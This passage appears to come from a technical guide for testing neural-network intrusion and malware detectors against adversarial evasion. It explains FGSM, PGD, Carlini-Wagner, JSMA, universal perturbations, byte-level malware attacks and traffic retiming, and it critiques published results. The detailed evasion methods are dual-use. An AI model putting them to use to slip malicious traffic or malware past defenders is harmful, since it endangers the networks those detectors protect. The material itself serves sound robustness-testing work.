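f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the network's raw output for class i, before it becomes a probability, and t is the class the attacker wants, here "benign". The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the input gets closer to being classified as benign. The number c balances the two. The margin κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack tries to push the input.

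For the two-unit detector, f is the score, with a minimum of −κ. With κ = 0 and c = 0.01, the best compromise lowers a by 0.005 and b by 0.015. This leaves the score at 0.05, so the attack fails. When c is 0.02 or more, the solution is the change DeepFool found, (−0.01, −0.03). With κ = 0.1 and c at least 0.04, the change doubles and the score falls to −0.1. A tester can use κ to set the kind of safety margin that Hartl and colleagues wanted against random network delays.

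Testers search for c because the right value differs from flow to flow. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used ten search steps with 500 iterations, chosen so that more iterations would not make the change smaller. The original formula keeps every input between 0 and 1, which suits pixels. For standardised traffic features, a tester has to substitute each feature's real limits.

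The Carlini-Wagner attack is strong partly because it uses the network's raw outputs. When a network is almost certain of its classification, the gradient of the usual loss can shrink to almost zero, leaving FGSM with no direction to follow. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes the attack's effectiveness against defensive distillation, a defence that retrains the network to smooth its responses, to these raw outputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes Carlini-Wagner as generally more powerful than FGSM but says it takes more computing time.

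### The fewest features: JSMA

An attacker may control only a few features, and changing every feature slightly may be harder than changing one by a large amount. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) to change only a few features.

JSMA calculates the slope of every class output F with respect to every feature. It then gives feature i a saliency score for the target class t:

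S[i] = 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise

The sums run over all the other classes. A high score means raising the feature makes the target class more likely and the others less likely. The attack raises the highest-scoring feature by a fixed amount θ, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the network's classification changes or it has changed as many features as the tester allows. A second version reverses the signs to pick features to lower.

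If a detector outputs two probabilities that add up to one, their slopes are equal and opposite, so JSMA picks the feature with the steepest slope in the useful direction. In the two-unit example, that feature is b, and lowering it by 0.05 while leaving a unchanged gives a score of −0.05.

Papernot and colleagues turned digits into a chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average. The change to each pixel could be large, though, because θ was large enough to take a pixel from blank to full ink. The Carlini-Wagner attack also has a version that limits the number of changed features. According to *Feature Squeezing*, this version runs the L₂ attack repeatedly, freezing the least important features each time, until the attack fails.

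| Attack | What it searches for | Change to (a, b) in the example | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | Highest loss within a cap, in one step | (−0.05, −0.05) | For a quick first check, where only a failure by the detector is informative |
| BIM or PGD, ε = 0.05 | Highest loss within a cap, in many steps | (−0.05, −0.05) | To measure recall at a stated budget |
| DeepFool | Nearest change of verdict | (−0.0102, −0.0306) | To estimate distances quickly over a whole test set |
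| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.1 | Smallest change with a margin | (−0.02, −0.06) | To challenge a detector that PGD failed to beat |
| JSMA, θ = 0.05 | Fewest changed features | (0, −0.05) | When the attacker controls few features |

### When the constraints decide the result

All of these attacks evade the two-unit detector if they can change both features freely. But suppose that a is a packet length, which padding can only increase, and that b depends on the server, so the attacker cannot set it. Each unit added to a raises h₁ by 2 and lowers h₂ by at most 1. The score can therefore only go up, so the attacker cannot evade the detector however much padding they add.

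The weights and the gradient are the same as before, so the constraints alone have decided the result.

In *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani tested a larger detector by using FGSM to perturb different groups of features. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and sorted the flows of CIC-IDS-2017 into benign traffic and individual attack types. They attacked only flows that the network had classified correctly. At ε = 0.01, FGSM changed the labels of 38.22% of these flows when it perturbed all 76 features, 17.35% when it perturbed only the statistics of forward packets, and 0.46% when it perturbed only header features, mostly flags.

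These percentages are a poor measure of evasion, because about 81% of the flows were benign, and a benign flow with a new label is a false alarm. Among malicious flows alone, the attack on all 76 features changed 88.5% of labels. This is still not an evasion rate, because it includes any malicious flow relabeled as a different attack, such as a denial-of-service flow relabeled as a port scan, which would still raise an alarm.

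### Does depth make a detector weaker?

elShehaby and Matrawy, in their draft of October 2025, trained five feedforward networks with one to five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked each with FGSM. They did the same with five matching networks on MNIST.

| Hidden layers | Traffic recall, no attack | Traffic recall, ε = 0.06 | Traffic recall, ε = 0.08 | Traffic recall, ε = 0.1 | Traffic accuracy, ε = 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
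|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.939 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 0.906 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.857 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.865 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.451 |

Without an attack, the extra layers made no useful difference to detection. At ε = 0.1, the single-layer network caught 70% of malicious flows and the five-layer network caught none. The five-layer network's accuracy was still 0.800 because about four-fifths of the test flows were benign.

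elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the drop to complexity. Traffic records have few features, 78 here against 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so they argue that a shallow network leaves little room for an attack and each added layer creates more. The results fit this only loosely. The networks differ in width as well as depth, and going from three layers to four multiplies the number of weights by almost five, yet recall rose slightly. Going from four to five adds only about 6% more weights, and recall fell to zero. Each result is a single figure with no range across training runs, so some of the differences may be chance.

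On MNIST the shallowest network did worst under attack, which is roughly the opposite pattern. That comparison is shaky too. The MNIST networks misclassified 9% to 13% of unaltered digits, compared with 1.7% for the fully connected network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. The two attacks also weren't equally strong, because a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for the traffic features but is measured on the pixel scale for the images.

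The study's biggest limitation is that it used only FGSM and applied it only to features. FGSM is most likely to miss evasions where the loss is sharply curved, so it is a poor basis for ranking networks whose losses may differ in curvature.

Running PGD on the same five networks could widen or close the gap between them. The existing result is a good reason not to add layers that don't improve detection, but it does not show that shallow detectors are safe.

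### Kitsune and attacks that cause false alarms

Gradient attacks also work on detectors trained without labelled attacks. One such detector, Kitsune, calculates more than 100 statistics for each packet and divides them among several autoencoders, which are feedforward networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders are trained on traffic assumed to be benign, so they reconstruct normal packets well and unusual ones badly. A final autoencoder combines their errors into one score, and a high score triggers an alarm.

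In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt these networks so that they could calculate gradients. They then attacked the networks with FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic net method, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes and so leaves most features unchanged. They tried both to hide malicious traffic and to make benign traffic look malicious. False alarms can help an attacker by overloading analysts or, if the detector blocks traffic, by cutting off legitimate users.

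In the experiments labelled as evasion, all four attacks succeeded every time, and the elastic net method changed only 1.21 features on average. In those labelled as false alarms, Carlini-Wagner and the elastic net method always succeeded, but FGSM succeeded only 4% of the time and JSMA never did.

The labels are probably the wrong way round. The "evasion" attacks started from 1,000 benign samples, and the only possible error on a benign sample is a false alarm. The printed formula for turning the score into a verdict also assigns high errors to the benign class. If the labels are swapped, false alarms were easy to cause and real evasion was harder. That makes sense for this kind of detector, because one extreme value is enough to make a packet look abnormal, while a malicious packet has to look normal in every respect to evade detection.

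The changes were also larger than the number of altered features suggests. Kitsune scales each feature to range from 0 to 1 in training, and the largest change in the elastic net attack averaged 4.49, more than four times that range. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect these changes to real traffic or check their effect on the receiving machine.

Their study is now mainly of historical interest. Mohammadian and colleagues mention two other papers from 2019, one that attacked three recently proposed detectors and another that attacked seven anomaly detectors without access to their internals. The 2020 packet-level attack by Han and colleagues is much stronger evidence that an attacker could evade Kitsune in practice.

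### Signs of a weak test

If the tester used only one-step attacks, a low success rate may just mean that those attacks were weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, FGSM failed to fool a network on some inputs even with a very large ε.

Success should also rise, or at least not fall, as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. But in tests by Mohammadian and colleagues, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the number of benign flows that changed label from 42,826 to 29,308 when FGSM could alter only time-based features. Letting an attack alter more features should not reduce its success either, because an effective attack would leave the unhelpful ones unchanged. Yet for one slow HTTP attack, FGSM succeeded on 70.08% of flows when it could alter forward, backward and flow-based features, but on only 25.45% when it could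 alter all features.

A simple check is to remove the attack's budget. An attacker who can change every feature of a malicious flow without limit can always evade detection by copying a benign flow's features. If the attack still fails, there is a fault in its code, its settings or its gradients.

Too few iterations can also make a detector look strong. With a step of 0.01 and five steps, PGD can move a feature by at most 0.05 from its starting point, so a test that starts from the original flow with a budget of 0.1 can use at most half of it. Kurakin and colleagues allowed for this by taking 20 steps of one unit for a budget of 16. Even enough steps to reach the edge of the budget may be too few. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) ran the Carlini-Wagner code against the networks that Mądry and colleagues had hardened, and the networks' measured robustness fell as the attack received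 more iterations. A tester should keep increasing the number of steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising, and report the settings at which it did.

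## Testing a convolutional network for evasion

FGSM and PGD only need a gradient, so a tester can run them unchanged on a convolutional neural network (CNN). But a CNN applies the same weights at every position and then pools the results, which changes the gradient and therefore which attacks work.

### From the verdict back to the input

A pooling layer replaces a group of filter outputs with a single number. Average pooling takes their mean, and max pooling takes the largest. Suppose a detector slides the filter (0.5, 1, 0.5) along a row of 20 inputs. The filter fits in 18 positions, and pooling turns the 18 outputs into one score, p.

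To find the gradient, the tester works backwards from the score. An input xⱼ in the middle of the row falls under three filter positions, so its slope is

∂p/∂xⱼ = 0.5gⱼ + gⱼ₋₁ + 0.5gⱼ₋₂

where gᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to the filter's output at position i, or zero if ReLU has switched that position off. Under average pooling, gᵢ is 1/18 at every active position. If all 18 are active, each of the 16 middle inputs has a slope of 2/18. The two inputs at each end have smaller slopes because fewer filter positions cover them. All 20 slopes add up to exactly 2, so lowering every input by ε lowers the score by 2ε.

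Suppose the background inputs are all 0.2 and a malicious pattern appears as 0.6, 1.0, 0.6. The score is then about 0.578. If the detector flags anything above 0.5, lowering every input by 0.04 reduces the score to about 0.498, and the pattern evades detection. The result is the same wherever the pattern sits among the middle inputs. At the end of the row the score starts lower, but it still drops by 0.08.

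Under max pooling, gᵢ is 1 at the position with the largest output and zero everywhere else. The score is now 1.6, the output at the filter position centred on the pattern, and only the three inputs under that position have a nonzero slope. Lowering each of those three by ε lowers the score by 2ε, as much as lowering all 20 would. Under average pooling, the same change to those three inputs would lower the score by ε/3.

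Max pooling gives most inputs a zero gradient, so a one-step attack can lower the score less than ε allows. Suppose the row also contains a fainter copy of the pattern, with a filter output of 1.5. With ε = 0.2, FGSM changes only the inputs under the stronger copy. That copy's output falls to 1.2, but the score falls only to 1.5 because the fainter copy's output is now the largest. PGD recalculates the gradient after each step, so it also weakens the fainter copy and lowers the score to 1.2.

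Max pooling also makes outputs easier to raise than to lower. An attacker can raise an output by adding one new match anywhere in the input, but has to weaken every strong match to lower it. If some filters respond to signs of benign content, the attacker can add content that triggers them and leave the malicious part unchanged.

### One perturbation for many inputs

In the average-pooling example, the slopes don't depend on the input values as long as every position stays active, so an attacker could compute one perturbation, called a universal perturbation, and add it to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found very small ones that made image classifiers misclassify most natural images. These perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were computed for.

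A purely linear feedforward detector also has fixed slopes, so shared filters are not the only cause. Sharing filters makes the slopes nearly the same from one position to the next, so the perturbation still works if the pattern moves. In the example, randomly shifting each input before classifying it would not help the defender.

Real networks have many filters, some of which lower the score, and different inputs switch off different positions. Many networks also pool over small areas and pass the results to a fully connected layer, which preserves approximate position. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) therefore suggests only that some of the universality might come from the structure of convolutional networks.

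Shifting stops some attacks. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) moved perturbations sideways across images and measured how often they still produced the chosen wrong class. The success rate of perturbations made for a single image fell to 10%, the level of chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept much of their effect. A tester should try a universal perturbation before trusting a defence that relies on shifting or cropping.

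Universal perturbations matter more for traffic than for images, because an attacker altering a live connection doesn't know what packets will come next. *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2021) tests such perturbations on three CNN-based systems that analyse encrypted traffic on Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom. The mathematics is the same as in intrusion detection, but the roles are reversed, since the classifier belongs to an eavesdropper and the person evading it is protecting their privacy.

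Their method trains a small network G that turns a random value z into a perturbation, by solving

maximise over G: E_z [ Σₓ ℓ( f(M(x, G(z))), f(x) ) ]

Here f is the classifier, ℓ is its loss, and the sum runs over many sample connections x. The function M makes each perturbation obey the constraints of network traffic. For example, it never removes a packet, and when it inserts one, it moves all the later packets back. Each z gives a different perturbation, so a defender cannot rely on learning to recognise a single one.

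Two of the systems, Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN, predict which website a user is visiting. In one test, their input was only the direction of each packet, as a row of 5,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the attack could only insert dummy packets.

| Dummy packets inserted | Deep Fingerprinting, share misclassified | Var-CNN, share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.2% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 49.6% | 80.3% |
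| 500 | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 98.2% |

The shares include connections that the classifiers got wrong even without the attack, about 8% for Deep Fingerprinting and 7% for Var-CNN. Even so, 500 packets were enough to make both nearly useless, and they increased traffic by 11%. Mockingbird, an earlier method that computes a separate perturbation for each connection, increased traffic by 56.5% and reduced Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy by only 59.8%. In principle, an attack fitted to each input should do at least as well as a universal one under the same rules, so Mockingbird probably did worse because its search was weaker, not because universal perturbations are inherently better.

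The third system, DeepCorr, matches traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, it detected 88% of true matches. Adversarial timing changes with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut this to 68%. Random changes of the same size cut it to 78%, so random noise alone could account for about half of the drop. Larger changes of 50 milliseconds reduced detection much more, from 79% to 21% at a stricter false positive rate of one in ten thousand.

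Nasr and colleagues also built the method into a working Tor add-on, which is stronger evidence than altered feature lists. However, the add-on runs at both ends of a link, and the receiving end removes the dummy packets. An intruder attacking someone else's server can't rely on the receiving end to do this, but a botnet operator can. *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) also presents a system that alters live traffic to evade these classifiers.

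### Raw bytes

Some CNNs read the bytes of a file instead of packets, and most published attacks on them concern Windows malware. Bytes are codes rather than quantities, so the small numerical difference between 64 and 65 has no useful meaning. The network therefore starts with an embedding, a table that turns each of the 256 possible byte values into a short list of learned numbers.

A table lookup has no slope, so a tester cannot calculate the gradient for the byte itself. The tester can instead calculate it for the embedding and look for a permitted byte value whose embedding lies roughly in the direction the gradient gives, so each choice is only approximate. The altered file must also run and do what it did before.

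In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) used this method against MalConv, a CNN that reads whole programs. They trained it on half of a set of 13,195 files, then tried to disguise 200 malicious files by adding bytes that the programs never use. With 10,000 added bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, 60% of the files evaded detection. Adding random bytes instead had little effect.

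Even before any attack, the network missed about 15% of malware. The 200 files were chosen at random from the malicious test samples, so the 60% may include some that the network would have missed anyway.

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, repeated the work at a much larger scale. They compared a MalConv trained on 12.5 million files with one trained on the public EMBER dataset and one trained on about 8,600 files. For each network, they attacked 400 malicious files that it had detected correctly. Their version of the 2018 attack failed on every file, possibly because some byte values kept cycling instead of settling. Unlike the original, their version also used a special marker for empty space at the end of a file.

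A simpler one-step attack worked only against the networks trained on more data. With 10,000 added bytes, it succeeded on 1% of files against the model with the least training data, 33% against the EMBER model and 71% against the model with the most. Suciu and colleagues think the first model had overfitted, and that a single gradient is more informative when the network has learned more about sequences of bytes. A low success rate against a badly trained detector therefore doesn't show that the architecture is robust.

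Random bytes never evaded detection in their tests. The earlier study had reported a success rate of up to 15% for random bytes, about the share of malware that its network missed without any attack.

The success against the largest model fits the way max pooling works. MalConv divides a file into as many as 4,195 blocks of 500 bytes, and each of its 128 filters keeps only its strongest match in the file. At most 128 blocks can therefore affect the classification, and the network discards their positions. Added bytes that match a filter more strongly replace its original match. The same study found that changing unused bytes already inside the file could be more effective per byte, because those bytes share a block with content the network already responds to.

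Later work found that the problem goes beyond added bytes. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) traced MalConv's verdicts back to its input and found that the network gave weight to parts of the file known to be useless for detection. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tested three white-box attacks in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. Two of them rewrite a program's instructions while preserving its behaviour, and these succeeded against undefended networks in 90% and 26% of cases. The third changes bytes the program does not run, and it succeeded in 84%. Training on the same type of attack reduced the rates to 5%, 6% and 30% respectively.

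*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested 30 Windows malware detectors, all trained on the same data, on later files and under attacks of increasing strength. Most deep networks that read bytes did well only right after deployment, while models that read features chosen by experts held up better over time and under attack. Detectors that treat a program as an image did badly on most measures.

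### Traffic drawn as images

Intrusion detectors can also take images as input. *A Review of Computer Vision Methods in Network Security* (2020) lists CNNs that use images in which each pixel represents a byte of traffic, and one that uses 8×8 images made from NSL-KDD. An attacker can run any image attack on these images, but then has to turn the altered image back into packets. This is impossible for NSL-KDD because its records contain statistics rather than packets.

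Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) introduced the PANDA attack in *PANDA*. It represents packets as an image that can be converted back into packets. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes how the attack works. PANDA writes each packet's arrival gap, addresses, ports and length as a row of 235 bits, and stacks 235 packets into a square image. The attacker trains a convolutional autoencoder on benign images as a surrogate for the real detector. Like Kitsune, the surrogate flags anything it reconstructs badly. The attacker then runs FGSM on the surrogate, changing only the 32 columns that hold the arrival gaps.

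Bunzel and Siwakoti found that when they converted the altered image back into traffic, saved it as packets and read it back, its scores returned almost to their original malicious level. Packet timestamps must be whole microseconds and in chronological order, which undoes much of the attack. Bunzel and Siwakoti accept that this limits the practical threat from the current version of PANDA, though a future attack could allow for the rounding.

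Their study focuses mainly on detecting such attacks and proposes two detectors. The first measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the arrival-gap columns. The second is a small feedforward autoencoder that takes only the arrival gaps as input. According to the abstract, both score 0.99 or higher on every measure.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it read | Altered images in memory | Altered traffic saved as packets |
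| Altered windows caught | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) |
| False alarms on clean windows | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |

The second detector's recall is thus slightly below the claim. The first detector failed badly on one device, a smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. Its average doesn't reflect this failure because it missed only 111 windows in all, so those two cases can account for at most about 150 of the 39,058 windows.

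Neither figure shows that the detectors would stop a determined attacker. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, and leave tests against an informed attacker for future work. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could optimise against the detectors directly, or change other fields and leave the arrival gaps looking normal. They also tested the first detector only on images in memory, which an attacker can't send over a network.

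The attack itself may have a more basic problem. To evade an autoencoder, the attacker must lower the reconstruction error, but the formula in the study adds a step that raises it. Bunzel and Siwakoti also describe the error as highest at ε = 0.5, the budget they select as best for evasion. This could be a mistake in the write-up. But if the code also raised the error, the altered images were easier to flag than the originals, and the detection rates are little evidence of how well real evasion would work. The study reports no evasion rate that would show which is the case.

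### Flow statistics

Convolution is least suited to rows of flow statistics, because the columns are in an arbitrary order, so a shared filter has no spatial structure to use.

Column order can still affect a convolutional network's score, though not a feedforward network's. In the earlier example with max pooling, the values 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 gave a score of 1.6 when they were side by side. If the same three values are far apart among the background inputs, the score is 1.2.

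The universal perturbation from the example also no longer makes sense here. Lowering every input by the same amount is plausible, within limits, for a row of packet sizes. With flow statistics, it would lower the duration, packet count and packet rate together, even though each depends on the other two.

A tester can measure how much column order matters by repeatedly shuffling the columns, retraining the CNN and rerunning the attack. If recall under attack varies as much between column orders as between a CNN and a feedforward network, the experiment does not support the claim that CNNs are more robust.

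## Testing a recurrent network for evasion

The order of packets matters in network traffic, unlike the order of columns in a flow record. A recurrent network takes this order into account by passing a state from each packet to the next. This creates a loop in the calculation, and the usual method of finding gradients, which works backwards from output to input, cannot handle a loop.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) removes the loop by unrolling the network. For a flow of ten packets, the tester writes out the update rule once per packet, with the same weights each time. This produces a ten-layer feedforward network that takes in a new packet at each layer. The tester can then compute the gradient with respect to every packet, and so can run FGSM, PGD and the other white-box attacks.

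### Gradients over ten packets

Suppose a detector has a single state that starts at zero and follows the rule

h(t) = 0.8h(t−1) + 0.5x(t)

where x(t) is a measurement of packet t, such as its scaled length, and h(10) is the score after ten packets. The last packet has a slope of 0.5. The contribution of an earlier packet shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each later step, so

∂h(10)/∂x(t) = 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵗ

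The slope is 0.4 for the ninth packet, about 0.164 for the fifth and about 0.067 for the first. The slopes for all ten packets add up to about 2.23. An attacker who lowers every packet's value by 0.1 therefore lowers the score by 0.223, about 4.5 times as much as by changing only the last packet.

This assumes a separate limit on each packet. If the limit applies to the total change across the flow, the best attack changes only the last packet. The attacker also can't alter the server's packets. If the attacker sends only the odd-numbered packets, the slopes for those packets add up to 0.99, less than half the total for all packets.

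Flows vary in length, so a tester should report results for short and long flows separately. In this example, a flow of 100 packets gives the attacker little extra room, because the slopes add up to only 2.5. If the network forgot nothing, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.8, and the slopes would add up to 50. Software tends to pad short flows with empty steps to process many flows together. The tester has to exclude these steps, or the attack will alter packets that don't exist.

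### Choosing which verdict to attack

Many recurrent detectors classify the traffic after every packet. In the example, the score after the third packet has slopes of 0.32, 0.4 and 0.5 for the first three packets and zero for all later ones. The slopes add up to 1.22, so the attacker has less influence over this classification than over the final one.

If the detector blocks a connection at the first alarm, the attack has to keep every score below the threshold. A tester who attacks only the final verdict could then count a flow as evasive even though the detector would have blocked it earlier. If the detector acts only when the flow ends, the final verdict is the right target.

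Some networks average their states over the whole sequence before classifying it. In the example, averaging reverses the order of importance. The first packet has a slope of about 0.22 and the last only 0.05, because the first packet affects all ten states and the last affects just one.

The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked was an LSTM of this averaging kind. Because words, like bytes, are codes, the attack replaced a word with the dictionary word whose embedding lay closest to the direction the gradient gave. It reversed the classification of all 2,000 reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of about 71. But the network had trained on these reviews and classified all of them correctly, compared with only 78.21% of new ones. Some of the altered reviews were also ungrammatical, such as one that began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

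They also attacked a network that produced a separate output at each of ten steps. To change one output without changing the others, they looked for inputs with a large gradient for that output and small gradients for the rest. In one example with artificial data, large changes to two input values altered two chosen outputs. An attacker could use the same method to change only the output that would raise an alarm, though the study gives no success rate for it.

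A tester with a recorded flow has an advantage over a live attacker because, in a real recurrent network, the slope for an early packet usually depends on later packets, which the attacker hasn't seen yet. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a method that doesn't unroll the network first, so in principle an attacker could add the changes to a signal such as speech as it arrives.

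### When the gradient vanishes

Over long sequences, gradients for early inputs can become too small for an attack to use. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) reports this for networks that read raw audio. Even with LSTM layers, the gradients for the first 60,000 data points were close to zero, and FGSM made meaningful changes only to the last few data points.

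An LSTM slows the shrinking of the gradient but doesn't stop it. The gradient through its memory is multiplied by the value of the forget gate at every step. With a gate of 0.99, about 91% of the gradient remains after nine steps, compared with 13% for a factor of 0.8. Even with a gate of 0.999, almost none remains after 60,000 steps.

A tiny slope may correctly indicate that an input has almost no effect. In the linear example, the first of 100 packets has a slope of about 10⁻¹⁰, and no realistic change to it would affect the final score. Other networks can be vulnerable despite a tiny slope. Suppose the first packet sets the state to tanh(4x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out near 1 and −1. At x = 1, the state is 0.9993 and the slope is about 0.005. Based on the slope, lowering x by 1 should lower the state by about 0.005, but the state falls to zero.

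An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would barely change this packet. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they would still change it by a full step. But over several hundred packets, the gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and then FGSM and PGD don't change the packet either.

A tester should plot gradient size against packet position. If the gradients for early packets are close to zero, the next step is to make large permitted changes to those packets and see whether the score changes. Attacking a verdict that the network gives early in the sequence also helps, because the gradient passes back through fewer steps.

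### An LSTM that reads packets

Hartl and colleagues tested a detector that reads traffic packet by packet, using three LSTM layers of 512 units each. For every packet, it receives the ports, protocol, length, direction, TCP flags and delay since the previous packet, then outputs a classification. On unaltered traffic, it detected 99.1% of attack flows in CIC-IDS-2017 but only 72.6% in UNSW-NB15.

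Under the rules described earlier, the attacks could only increase packet sizes and delays. Carlini-Wagner worked best and FGSM worst. With Carlini-Wagner, Hartl and colleagues disguised about 80% of attack samples while keeping the changes within a distance they considered acceptable. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the scaled features. They did not run the altered attacks against real servers.

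Raising the limit on the size of each change hardly improved PGD's success. Hartl and colleagues think Carlini-Wagner did better because it uses the detector's raw outputs, which is plausible because the detector gave most verdicts with near-total confidence. Testing with PGD alone would have made the detector seem more robust than it was.

The first few packets influenced the detector most. For most attack types, its confidence rose over those packets and then stayed close to 1. Hartl and colleagues also varied one feature of one packet at a time, leaving the state from earlier packets unchanged, and found that changes to later packets made almost no difference.

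In the ten-packet example, by contrast, the last packet has the largest slope. An LSTM can keep an early decision in its memory, so a tester can't tell from the update rule alone which packets an attacker should change. Hartl and colleagues altered one packet at a time in this experiment, so their results don't rule out an attack that changes many later packets together.

For the slow DoS attack Slowloris, the detector treated longer delays as more suspicious. The attacker would therefore benefit from sending some packets sooner, but the rules allowed only longer delays, so the test may have overstated the difficulty of evasion for this attack.

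### Unimportant features that an attacker can use

Hartl and colleagues found that a feature's contribution to accuracy was a poor guide to whether an attacker would target it. They trained a version of the network with features missing at random, then measured how much accuracy fell without each one. Removing the destination port lowered accuracy by 0.025, removing packet length lowered it by only 0.001, and removing the delay between packets made no measurable difference. Yet length and delay were the only two features the attacks changed.

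A feature can add nothing to accuracy if other features carry the same information. The network may still rely on it when it is present, so an attacker can change the classification by altering it. Hartl and colleagues call this potential feature sensitivity, to distinguish it from importance. They estimate it with mutual information, which measures how much can be inferred about the network's classification from a feature's value.

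One defence is to remove the features an attacker can change. Removing packet length and delay as features in both directions stopped every attack in the test, because the attacker had nothing left to alter. This result may not hold against an attacker who can add packets or choose a different port. Removing the two features only for packets sent towards the victim still let botnets evade detection, because they control both sides of the exchange.

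| Features removed | Correct verdicts per packet |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Length and delay, towards the victim only | 98.0% |
| Length and delay, both directions | 96.7% |

Accuracy per flow fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. The larger drop per packet suggests that length and delay help most with early predictions, which matter when a detector has to stop an attack before it finishes.

### The Adversarial Robustness Score

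Hartl and colleagues also proposed a single number for how far an attacker has to alter traffic, the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS):

ARS = (1/⌈N/2⌉) · Σ dₛ, summed over the ⌈N/2⌉ smallest distances

N is the number of attack flows, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of that, rounded up. The distance dₛ is how far the attack moved flow s to make it evasive, or infinity if the attack failed. If five flows have distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 3 and infinity, the ARS is the mean of the three smallest, 0.5. A higher score means a more robust detector.

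Using only the nearer half keeps a few extreme flows from dominating the average. But if the attack fails on more than half of the flows, the ARS is infinite, however many of the others evade detection. This happened with one class of port scan in CIC-IDS-2017, where recall never fell below 66% but up to about a third of the flows could go undetected. A tester should therefore always report the attack's success rate with the ARS.

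The score also depends on how the tester scaled the features, and a weak attack will raise it by making larger changes than evasion requires. It is most useful for comparing versions of one detector under the same attack. Unlike recall, it showed that slow HTTP attacks, which the detector caught easily, were also surprisingly easy to disguise.

Adversarial training raised the score steadily. Hartl and colleagues added one disguised copy of each attack flow to the training data, then alternated between retraining the network and improving the disguises. After a few passes through the data, they could no longer disguise a significant number of flows in most attack categories, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. However, they used the same kind of attack, Carlini-Wagner, for both training and testing, so another attack might have done better.

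### Retiming an attack to look benign

In one well-known timing attack, the attacker rather than the defender uses the recurrent network. *TANTRA* (Sharon, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains an LSTM on benign traffic from the target network to predict the delay before each packet, using recent timing and the sizes of the previous and current packets. It then sends the attack's packets at the predicted times without changing their contents. The attacker needs a recording of benign traffic but no access to the detector.

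They tested an autoencoder, KitNET (the neural network inside Kitsune) and an isolation forest, a tree-based method that flags records that are easy to separate from the rest. None of these detectors is recurrent, so the results show that changing the timing of traffic can help attacks evade detection, but not that it works against recurrent detectors.

With an LSTM that looked back over three packets, the average detection rate across eight attacks fell from 61.19% to 2.06%. Across nine combinations of detector and attack, lengthening the history from three packets to 150 lowered the average from 2.98% to 0.10%. The headline success rate of 99.99% is harder to interpret, because the detectors missed almost 39% of the malicious traffic before any retiming. The isolation forest initially detected only 0.83% of the traffic from Mirai, a botnet, so retiming could lower that rate very little.

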